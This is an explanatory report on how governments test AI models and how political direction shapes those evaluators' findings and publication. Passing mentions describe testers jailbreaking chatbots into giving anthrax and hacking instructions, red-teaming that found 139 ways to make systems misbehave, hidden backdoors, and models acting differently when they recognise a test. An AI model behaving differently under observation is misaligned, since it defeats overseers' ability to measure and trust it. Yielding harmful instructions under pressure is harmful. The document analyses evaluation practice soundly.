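# Independence and political influence in government evaluations of AI models

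## Who tests AI models for governments, and how a test is made

A government evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities, risks or behaviour that a state body carries out or commissions. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a few companies build them. Britain and the United States each created an office to test such models in November 2023, when few officials had the technical knowledge to judge what the companies told them, and other governments later did the same. Officials now use the results to help decide whether a model may be released or exported, whether a ministry should buy it, and how seriously to take a foreign competitor.

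Ministers and their appointees set the tasks of the government offices that test AI models, choose their heads, fund them and can stop them from publishing a report. This doesn't make a finding false, but anyone deciding how much to rely on it needs to know who could have shaped it and at what point. That requires some knowledge of the offices and how they make a test.

### The offices

The American centre has had three names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, founded it as the US AI Safety Institute after a directive from President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Since autumn 2026 it has been called CAISSI, the name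 on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to that page, its duties include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for national-security risks, and assessments of "adversary" systems. The centre has no statute of its own and cannot compel companies to do anything. A bill that would give it a statute and $20 million a year was still before Congress in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

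Published figures for the centre's budget differ. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), gives $10 million a year, and FedScoop reports the same amount for fiscal 2026 and each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million. It adds to the $10 million that Congress provides each year half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for upgrading government systems, which the centre draws over two years. The loan is probably the $10 million award in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), a release from GSA, the government's purchasing agency, though GSA described it as an investment.

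Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has much more money. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also has no regulatory power. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. At the exchange rate in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that is about $88 million, nearly nine times the American appropriation, or just under six times the figure with the loan. The Associated Press ratio (about one-eighth) and Transformer's (almost six times) are therefore roughly the same comparison with different American figures. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, which would give the US centre about thirty people.

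Some sources give larger British figures, such as the £240 million for 2025 in Mint's *AI oversight*. Since the annual budget is £66 million, that sum must cover several years, which makes it a poor comparison with one year of American funding. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute a further £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period this covers, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms only that the delivered Budget included the money.

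The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike the two offices above, is backed by a statute. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. These enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the British think tank BISI. Developers still do much of the testing. The Act recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

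China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, answers to the Communist Party's leadership as well as to the state. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. The assessment covers political content, among other things. Separately from this process, China has formed an institute similar to the British one, according to The New York Times.

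### From a model to a decision

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's model Mythos and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. Such a test has ten steps. Someone chooses the model, the question, the benchmarks and the reference models, decides how hard to push the model, and scores it. Someone then drafts a report, clears it and publishes it, and someone, usually someone else, uses it in a decision.

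Anthropic had as much say as UK AISI in the choice to test Mythos. Testing a model before its release requires pre-deployment access, which means the developer lets outsiders use a system that its customers cannot yet use. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave this access. Open-weight models are easier to test because their developers publish the weights, the long lists of numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. CAISI therefore did not need permission from the Chinese company Z.ai to assess its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Politicians influence which models are tested through an office's mandate, since an office ordered to assess adversaries' systems can hardly avoid testing them.

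The question a test is meant to answer determines most of its design. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before deciding how, and then to define exactly what ability they mean to measure. "Is this model dangerous?" is too broad to measure, so evaluators need a narrower question, such as whether the model can complete a particular 32-step attack on a corporate network. UK AISI has given that task, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ministers choose the field, and technical staff usually turn it into a measurable question. The fields differ by country. CAISI's mandate stresses "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological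 or chemical weapons, while UK AISI also studies how chatbots manipulate people.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so that different models can be given the same test. Technical staff normally choose it from public collections or their own stock. If the tasks are so easy that every good model gets nearly all of them right, the scores no longer separate the models, and evaluators call the benchmark saturated. If the questions are on the internet, a model may have been trained on them, in which case a high score reflects memory. Evaluators usually address this with a held-out benchmark, whose questions they keep private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme built on this idea. However, outsiders cannot inspect private questions to judge their quality.

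A score means little on its own. Whether 10% on a hard test is weak or alarming depends on how human experts or other models do. The models an evaluator chooses for this comparison are called reference models. The same score may look impressive next to last year's best model but mediocre next to this month's. Staff can choose the reference models on technical grounds, but an official who commissions a comparison can also make the choice for them by asking how the country's own models compare with a rival's.

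The next step, elicitation, is probably the least familiar and one of the most consequential. It covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and settings that an evaluator uses to draw out what a model can do. A model given a clumsy prompt and no tools may fail at a task it could otherwise manage, so weak elicitation makes a model look safer, or less capable, than it is. Too much tuning to one test can also mislead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore says that marking should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings can vary. If the aim is to find the most each model can do, a fair test may require different prompts for different models, with a record of every change and its effect.

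Effort matters just as much when testing a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The New York Times watched a UK AISI team send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. A team that stopped after one hour might have reported that the safeguards held. Whoever sets the testers' hours and computing budget therefore influences the result, and for an unreleased model that is partly the developer. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently when they do, a problem nobody has solved.

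Scoring involves some judgement. Open-ended answers are often marked by another language model using a rubric written by staff, and the International Network wants evaluators to check its marks against human judgement on a representative sample. Scores are also subject to statistical noise. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and those questions are a random sample of all the ones the evaluator might have asked. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about 10 points either way, so a rival model that scores 66 may be no better. NIST statisticians have proposed a more refined way to calculate such margins and tried it on 22 leading models, but the evaluator still decides whether to publish them.

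There is a fair amount of written guidance on the steps up to this point, but less on how to describe the results in a report. The International Network's guide ends with debugging and leaves out the interpretation of results, though the draft standard in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* has a part on analysis and reporting. The evaluators and their managers still choose the wording and decide which results go in the summary and which in an appendix. For example, if a model completes a simulated attack in three attempts out of ten, they could truthfully write that it "can break into a corporate network" or that it "fails more often than not", and a hurried reader would take away very different things from the two descriptions.

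Clearance is permission to release the report. It is a reasonable step because a report could contain a usable recipe for an attack or a company's trade secrets. Permission may come from the office's director, the parent department or higher up. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop issuing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report that relies on unnamed sources. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan for three senior CAISI officials to answer directly to the White House.

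A government testing office can publish a full report or a summary, or share its findings only with the developer and security agencies. UK AISI does some of each and keeps much of its research private. Developers also publish some findings in the model cards or system cards they issue with a new model. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI in the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and none credited to CAISI.

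The last step is using the result, which evaluators seldom control. Under an agreement of March 2026, CAISI supplies GSA with tools and advice for testing models that federal agencies might buy. Developers regularly fix the vulnerabilities that UK AISI reports to them. At other times, a result may have little influence. When the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline. According to Transformer, a struggle among presidential advisers settled the matter with little regard for what the testers had found.

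### Access by consent

In its story on CAISSI, the Associated Press contrasted AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers in the United States crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards. American and British AI evaluators cannot order a company to hand over a model. Their access to unreleased models is almost entirely voluntary, and a company can limit the access it grants.

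Private evaluators have best documented how companies limit access to their models. NPR cites SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but SecureBio received four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A government office presumably has more bargaining power than a nonprofit, but without a law it must still negotiate for access. Evaluators also do not learn how a company made a model just by getting access to it. UK AISI advertises "privileged access" to developers' approaches, whereas the New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Perhaps both are right and the access is partial, but in any case the companies decide how much to share.

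The offices also recruit from the industry. UK AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic who sold his stake after he joined. It would be hard to staff such an office otherwise, because few people have the skills. OpenAI has also publicly asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and more responsibility. The request may be sincere, and CAISI could certainly use the money. But CAISI depends on politicians for its budget and on companies for access, and one of its more prominent advocates is a company whose models it tests.

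## What independence means, and which political direction is legitimate

In November 2026 an Associated Press story published by ABC News described CAISSI as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The same sentence mentioned a request that its officials report informally to a White House office. Both could be true, because an office has independence from a particular party in a particular decision. CAISSI could be free of the AI companies when it scores a model and still need the Commerce Secretary's consent to publish the score.

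American rules on agencies' own use of AI show why it matters whom a reviewer is independent of. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) notes that budget-office memos from both the Biden and the Trump administrations require an independent reviewer to look for gaps in an agency's assessment of a risky system. This reviewer works inside the agency, and so may be independent of the team that wants to use the system, but hardly of the agency's head.

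For a testing office, at least six decisions matter:

- Leadership: can officials dismiss the head because they dislike a result?
- Money: can they cut the budget for the same reason?
- Subject: who decides which models and which dangers the office tests?
- Method: who picks the benchmarks, the reference models and the elicitation?
- Finding: who decides what the results show?
- Publication: who can stop, delay or reword the report?

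Control over leadership and money has its effect mostly by influencing the other decisions. For example, a director who expects to lose her job over an unwelcome finding may soften it without being told to.

An evaluator is formally independent if laws or rules protect it from direction. Its actual independence is how far it decides its methods, findings and publications without direction. Either can exist without the other, since a minister may leave an unprotected office alone for years, and a director protected by statute may still follow informal suggestions from the minister's adviser. An evaluator's legal powers over developers are separate from its independence. The EU's AI Act strengthens the AI Office's powers, but the power to fine a company doesn't protect the Office from direction by the Commission, which it is part of.

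Independence also does not guarantee accuracy. A laboratory that nobody directs may use a clumsy prompt and report that a dangerous model is harmless, while staff whom a minister orders to call a foreign model insecure may be correct. Impartiality, which means not favouring one side, is also distinct from independence, since a scientist whom no minister can pressure may still hope for a job with a developer. Competence requires skilled people and computing power, which is why Ho and colleagues treat independence and resources as separate problems.

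Independence matters because it affects how much a reader can learn from a report. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be secure or insecure. Honest testers would call an insecure model insecure 90% of the time, and a secure model insecure 20% of the time. If they report that the model is insecure, the reader should now put the chance that it is at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If officials would have changed half of all favourable reports to unfavourable ones, the figure drops to about 61%. If they would have changed every one, it stays at 50%, and the reader has learned nothing. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. An evaluation is compromised if interference shaped its design, finding or publication. Its conclusion may still be true, but the reader needs other evidence to know that.

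### Choosing the test and choosing the answer

A common view is that politicians may choose what evaluators test, but not what the evaluators conclude. Taxpayers fund the office, and a chemist has no special authority on which dangers deserve their money first. But winning an election does not qualify anyone to judge whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. This division is part of what philosophers call the value-free ideal of science. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) describes the ideal as allowing outside values to influence the choice of topic but not the assessment of evidence.

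NIST, CAISI's parent agency, made much the same distinction under presidents of both parties. NIST's *Scientific Integrity* (2019), a directive from Trump's first term, lets Congress, the Commerce Department and NIST's managers decide which technical programmes to pursue, but treats distorting or suppressing valid results as a violation. Its replacement under Biden, NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), allows political appointees to set research priorities but forbids suppressing findings for political purposes.

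Political direction is any instruction or pressure from elected or politically appointed officials on an evaluator's work, and much of it is unobjectionable. Interference is political direction that changes a finding, or its publication, for reasons other than evidence or a stated and reviewable public interest. The definition includes public interest partly because an accurate report may still contain usable instructions for an attack. A deeper difficulty is that evaluators cannot reach most findings on evidence alone.

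### Why evidence does not settle "acceptable risk"

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely proves a scientific claim, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. It takes more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. This is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when the evidence falls short of proof.

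Rudner gives no formula, but a simple one illustrates his point. Let p be the probability that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, M the harm of missing that danger, and F the harm of a false alarm. A warning is worth giving when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is greater than F / (F + M). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. On the same evidence, an evaluator who puts p at 30% should therefore warn in the second case but not the first. The decision depends on M and F as well as p, and no benchmark supplies M or F.

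A testing office can publish the 30% with its margin of error and leave the rest to others. This lets readers with different fears reach their own verdicts, but the office still has to use judgement in the earlier steps. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey recommended this approach in 1956, according to a handbook chapter by Heather Douglas that reviews the debate (Douglas, in *Values in Science*). Rudner had already argued that anyone who states that the probability is 30% is accepting the claim that the evidence supports that figure. Some philosophers think this argument fails, and Isaac Levi, another critic of Rudner, held that scientists should apply the same standards of inference whatever the social consequences.

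Douglas shows this with a study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a contaminant, for two years and then examined their livers under a microscope. Over 12 years, three sets of evaluations of the slides differed on which changes were malignant. Before anyone had calculated a result, each expert who classified a doubtful slide risked either a false alarm or a missed cancer. People who grade a chatbot's answers face the same choice. If an answer contains most of a dangerous recipe but lacks a crucial step, they have to count it as a success or a failure.

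Phrases like "acceptable risk" and "adequate safeguards" hide these judgements. UK AISI's testers needed six hours to get hacking tips out of ChatGPT. That time is a measurement, but whether safeguards that last that long are adequate depends on who might attack them and how much damage would follow. Ministers who insist that evaluators alone decide what is "acceptable" are delegating a political decision, and evaluators take it on when they present their answer as a technical finding.

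Douglas's own solution is to restrict the roles that values may play. In a direct role, a value is a reason for a choice. She allows this when people choose projects and methods, and when they decide what to do with the results. In an indirect role, a value only helps people judge whether the evidence is sufficient, given the consequences of error. She allows only an indirect role when scientists interpret evidence, because otherwise a preference for a conclusion would count as a reason to believe it. A minister's fear of bioterrorism is therefore a good reason to fund a test, and may be a good reason to set the threshold for a warning at 10% rather than 50%, but it is not a reason to mark a wrong answer as right.

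Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, finds the distinction ambiguous. As Douglas reports the objection, it is unclear whether she means the logical role that a value plays or the difference between intended and unintended consequences. She answers that she means the logical role. Applying the distinction is harder, because nobody can see another person's reasoning. Douglas suggests watching how people respond to new evidence. An official who demands more certainty and then accepts stronger evidence when it arrives probably has a high threshold. If no result would satisfy him, he either cares about only one kind of error or has already chosen his answer.

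Officials may therefore also decide how cautious a verdict should be, provided they do so in writing, before the results come in, and for every model alike. The timing is essential because an official who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can produce almost any verdict without changing the scores. The evaluators should publish their estimate as well as the verdict, so that readers with other priorities can apply a different threshold. These requirements fit Rudner's conclusion that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make.

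### The case for political control

Someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and there is a serious argument that voters should be able to remove whoever decides. Evaluators are unelected and come from a small profession with its own concerns, often from the companies they test. If they could set their own tasks and thresholds without answering to anyone, "independence" would mean that a few dozen specialists made policy on a technology that affects everybody.

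President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, rests partly on a complaint of this kind. It accuses federal health officials of accepting a teachers' union's edits to their guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic. It also cites a fisheries agency that relied on a worst-case projection for right whales that it believed was very likely wrong, until a court overturned the agency's opinion. According to the order, the agency had weighted one error so heavily that its preference ended up in the science. The order tells agencies to avoid highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. This is a political choice about which errors to risk, but the president made it openly, in advance and for agencies in general. It is fair to ask him whether the choice is wise for AI models, where the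 unlikely case may be the one that kills people.

There is also a practical argument for closeness to power, since independence is of little use to an evaluator whom nobody consults before a decision. Some people in the ABC News story think that bringing CAISI nearer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), an article in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal, judged that CAISI had the right focus but too little capacity.

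These are good arguments for political control over the subject, the budget and the use of the results, but poor arguments for control over findings. Voters can hold a minister accountable for releasing a model despite a published warning, but not for deleting a warning they never saw. The testers' access to the president is also less useful to him if they know which answer he wants, since he then learns only what he already believed.

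### Five hard cases

Suppose a minister orders the office to test only foreign models. This is legitimate, because a government may worry more about foreign systems and its priorities should guide the choice of what to test. But the resulting reports cannot support the claim that foreign models are more dangerous than domestic ones, because nobody has run the same tests on the domestic ones. A choice of subject can distort the overall picture even when every report is accurate. Douglas cites the philosopher Hugh Lacey, who defends value-free inference but still objects that researchers put far more effort into genetically modified crops than into local agro-ecology. If the minister also forbids the tests of domestic models needed to interpret a foreign model's score, the order interferes with the method.

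A minister may also delay a report so that a company can fix a security flaw, as long as the flaw is real, the delay has an end date and the finding stays the same. Publishing before the fix would help attackers while users were still unprotected. NIST's 2024 directive forbade only "unreasonable delay". The office can often publish everything except the dangerous details immediately. Once the company releases its fix, the minister needs a new reason for any further delay.

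Choosing the comparison model is different, because it can change the finding. If a foreign model scores 60 on a test, last year's best domestic model 50 and this month's 75, the report will show the foreign model ahead of the older domestic model but well behind the newer one. The minister may ask a general question, such as how the foreign model compares with the best domestic model on sale on the day of the test. Evaluators should then choose the model that fits that description. If the minister names the model, especially after seeing some scores, that is interference unless there is a published reason that would survive outside criticism.

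If she leaves the report alone but rewrites the press release, she may add what the government intends to do about the findings, under her own name. If she adds a claim that the report doesn't support, or changes "may" to "does", she is interfering. The intact report is only a partial defence, because most people will read the release or a news story based on it, which makes the release part of how the office publishes its finding. Trump's order also requires employees to keep their communication of scientific information consistent with the underlying analysis and to convey its uncertainty. Outsiders can easily detect such interference by comparing the two documents.

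A request to rerun a test after an unwelcome result is the hardest case to judge. Tests go wrong, and an official who spots a broken tool or an outdated version of the model should ask for another run. But repeated reruns make a false clearance more likely. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time because of chance variation. Over five independent runs, the probability of at least one false clearance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An official who keeps asking for reruns until the model is cleared, and publishes only the last result, can therefore usually get the result he wants even if the testers are honest. A rerun is legitimate if he gives a technical reason that would have applied equally to a welcome result, and if the office publishes both runs. A rerun that replaces the first result because somebody disliked it is interference, even if the second result is correct.

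### What American rules forbid, and who enforces them

Federal scientific-integrity rules cover some of these cases. They have changed twice since early 2025, and the strongest version is no longer in force. NIST's 2024 directive applied expressly to political appointees, defined political interference, and banned it from the design, conduct and reporting of research. It barred officials, including press officers, from asking scientists to present their findings in a way that made them less accurate. Scientists could also review documents that relied heavily on their work, which would have helped with the rewritten press release.

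Trump's order returned agencies to the integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office. *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026), a review of agency websites for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that for NIST this meant the 2019 directive. That directive still rejects non-scientific interference in reporting results, with exceptions for legal bans, privacy, trade secrets and national security. However, its ban on suppression names only NIST's managers and scientists as possible offenders, so it is harder to apply to an instruction from above them.

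The order adds nine principles, including reproducibility, transparency and unbiased peer review. It also requires agency heads to publish the data, analyses and conclusions behind scientific information that clearly affects important policies, where law and security allow. On its face, this favours publishing CAISI's assessments. But when an agency action concerns national security, the agency's head decides how far the order applies. Much of CAISI's work concerns national-security risks, so the Commerce Secretary could probably exempt a good part of it. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

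The main dispute is about who judges violations. The order gives this job to a "senior appointee" chosen by the agency's head and makes the resulting process the only one available, unless another law requires otherwise. Barbati-Dajches objects that the work previously belonged to integrity officers whose jobs did not depend on who was president. FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies, finds nothing in the order to prevent political interference before scientists release their findings. Its *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) also objects that an appointee may decide which findings need correction and discipline those responsible. This slightly overstates the appointee's disciplinary power, which is limited to referring cases to personnel officials. The order also asks agencies to protect dissenting scientific views. Still, a political appointee would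 rule on complaints of political interference, and the accused might be a colleague or a superior.

The Commerce Department's scientific integrity rules remained unsettled for over a year. A departmental order of January 2025 required an integrity officer in every bureau. By August the department had suspended the order and expected to replace it by the end of the year, according to its *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025). The replacement, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), took effect on 19 August 2026, together with a separate order on Gold Standard Science listed in the department's *Updates*.

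Under the new rules, the Secretary appoints a senior employee as the department's integrity officer, who reports to the Deputy Secretary. If the Secretary appoints nobody, the Deputy Secretary or a delegate does the job. A bureau with its own procedures investigates its own cases and reports on them to the officer twice a year. For other bureaus, the officer decides whether a complaint deserves an investigation, picks a committee of five employees to carry it out, and makes the final decision. The one real safeguard against officials judging their own offices is that complaints about people directly supervised by the offices of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary go to the department's Inspector General.

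The new order bans falsification, which includes leaving out results so that the record misrepresents the research. An appointee who made staff delete an embarrassing score might well violate it. Shelving a whole report is a less clear violation, because the order no longer defines "political interference". Barbati-Dajches wants Congress to pass the Scientific Integrity Act, introduced in the Senate in 2026, which would require agencies to prohibit interfering with findings or suppressing them. The department's current rules cover its personnel, including political appointees, and its contractors and grantees, but not White House staff.

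## How governments steer their evaluators: leaders, mandate, money and publication

Most of the reported political direction of the American testing centre since 2025 has come from the White House, and the Commerce Department's integrity rules do not cover White House staff. Much of what the public knows about this direction comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Some clearly had good access, but several were taking sides in a fight over who should control AI testing. Official documents and named people are more reliable evidence, though they seldom explain why something happened.

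| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | NIST leaves a study of weaknesses in AI systems unpublished | Unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | NIST drops "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from an agreement with research partners | A document, as a magazine described it |
| June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick renames the institute CAISI | Official document, named official |
| April 2026 | The White House removes CAISI's director after four days | Several news organisations; unnamed sources for the reason |
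| About April 2026 | Lutnick invites two White House officials to co-manage CAISI | One unnamed official |
| May 2026 | A notice of testing agreements disappears from the centre's website | News reports; unnamed sources for who ordered it |
| June 2026 | White House officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
| June 2026 | Commerce restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models | News reports and a letter from five senators |
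| July 2026 | CAISI publishes two assessments of Chinese models, and its next director resigns | Official documents; the director's own confirmation |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Official documents |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to move three CAISSI officials | One unnamed official |
| November 2026 | Former officials describe informal reporting to the White House | Two unnamed sources |
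| November 2026 | CAISSI publishes draft guidance on testing | Official document |

### Mandate

Politicians steer an evaluator most openly when they change its job. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised agreement to the outside researchers who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. The earlier text had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from them. The new text dropped all three and asked the partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The partners could still study safety or fairness with their own money. This is one of the better-supported episodes of 2025 because Wired was reporting the wording of a document, but that wording does not show who ordered the change.

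Three months later Lutnick also removed "safety" from the institute's name. He said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. At the same time, the centre received a new list of duties, which NIST still publishes with updated wording.

Some of those duties have little to do with measurement. The centre must defend American technology abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. But it must also look for dangers in American models, and if its staff report a serious one, they give foreign regulators a reason to act. This conflict can affect which findings the staff are keen to publish, even if nobody pressures them.

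The duties are also lopsided. The centre assesses the capabilities of both "U.S. and adversary" systems, but the item on security vulnerabilities, covert behaviour and malign foreign influence mentions only adversaries' systems. A government may reasonably worry more about a rival's software than its own, but if the centre looks for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave on cue) only in Chinese models, it will miss any in American ones.

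The renaming of AI in autumn 2026 is much weaker evidence of steering. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and federal bodies now write "super intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November, and that Marine Corps guidance applies the new term to the same technologies under the same rules. So the order did not single out the testing centre. But it does oblige technical staff to use a promotional term, which could mislead readers because "superintelligence" normally means a machine far more capable than any human.

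### Leaders

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI. Several news organisations reported the removal, which does not seem to be in dispute, but the reason is less certain. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times reported that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign, and that some officials felt this stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. Transformer wrote that people attributed the move partly to antipathy towards the company. By July, Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight* presented Burns's ties to Anthropic as the reason without qualification, though it cited no new evidence.

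In February, according to Straight Arrow News, the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic because the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. A general concern about links to industry doesn't explain Burns's removal very well. There is a reasonable case for keeping a recent Anthropic employee away from tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors, but the usual remedy is for the employee to step aside from those decisions. The people who hired Burns presumably knew where he had worked, and in July CAISI's head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. If Burns was removed because of the feud with Anthropic, later directors have learned that they can lose the job over ties to a company in conflict with the government.

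Chris Fall took over that same month and confirmed his resignation on 20 July, after about three months. Straight Arrow News gives no reason for it. The Commerce Department said at the time that it could name a permanent director within weeks. In November, the Associated Press story published by ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent director and that the head of NIST was also its acting director. Running NIST leaves him less time to defend a small office, and he remains acting director only until his superiors choose somebody else. This is a reason to expect weak resistance to political pressure, but no account shows him giving way to any.

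### Reporting lines and money

In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The source, an unnamed White House official, said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI. The following month, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press about a request for CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

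A planned move is different from an informal request, and neither report cites a written order. But the White House official, who was defending the plan, and the former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, gave broadly consistent accounts, so the White House probably did gain more direct control over the centre. The stated reason is also plausible. When several offices have a say in AI policy, a testing centre three levels down in another department can easily learn of a decision too late to contribute.

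A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre in about April, six months before the October report. If so, Cairncross was one of the centre's managers when he reportedly told it in June to stop publishing. The instruction would then have been formally an ordinary use of his authority, whatever its motive. It would also be hard to review, since an employee's complaint about Kratsios or Cairncross to the department's integrity officer would probably fail.

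In October, Trump added another authority. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes a group under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose leaders report to the president and his chief of staff. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the appointments framed model safety as a national-security matter needing executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that a civilian laboratory of about thirty people does not, but they rarely publish what they find. The centre's reports were useful to outsiders because it could publish them.

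A small budget has limited the centre's work, but none of the published accounts links a change in its budget to a particular finding. Congress gave it the same $10 million for several years while the models and its duties multiplied. According to Transformer, some lawmakers wanted to authorise far more, and one draft bill proposed $100 million, but a House rule stopped them from offering amendments above a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. An evaluator with little money can still be independent, but it runs fewer tests and depends more on the companies and agencies that provide it with access or computing power.

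### Publication

The earliest case began in October 2024, before Trump returned to office. NIST took part in a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, at a computer-security conference near Washington. Over two days, a few dozen researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. They also found shortcomings in the government's guidance for testing such systems. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published the study. Its unnamed sources said the study was one of several AI documents that the agency held back for fear of clashing with the incoming administration.

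If that is right, NIST's managers held the study back without being ordered to, because they guessed that the new president's appointees would want them to. There may have been other reasons too, since a person who was at NIST at the time told Wired that it had become very difficult to get papers out even under Biden. Self-censorship of this kind is hard to prove because there is no instruction to leak. It is also hard to classify, because interference requires political direction and here there may have been only the expectation of it. The effect on readers was the same, since they never saw the 139 results.

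In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The notice then disappeared from its website, and Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed it without explanation. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. In early June, the first entries on NIST's updated news list were an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and an agreement with a nonprofit, with nothing on the three companies. The deleted notice had told the public which companies' unreleased models the government was examining, though it contained no findings.

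Trump signed that order on 2 June. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. The centre could keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal attributed all of this to unnamed people. The only official it cited by name, the White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the halt. She said that the entire administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross for protecting the public while promoting innovation.

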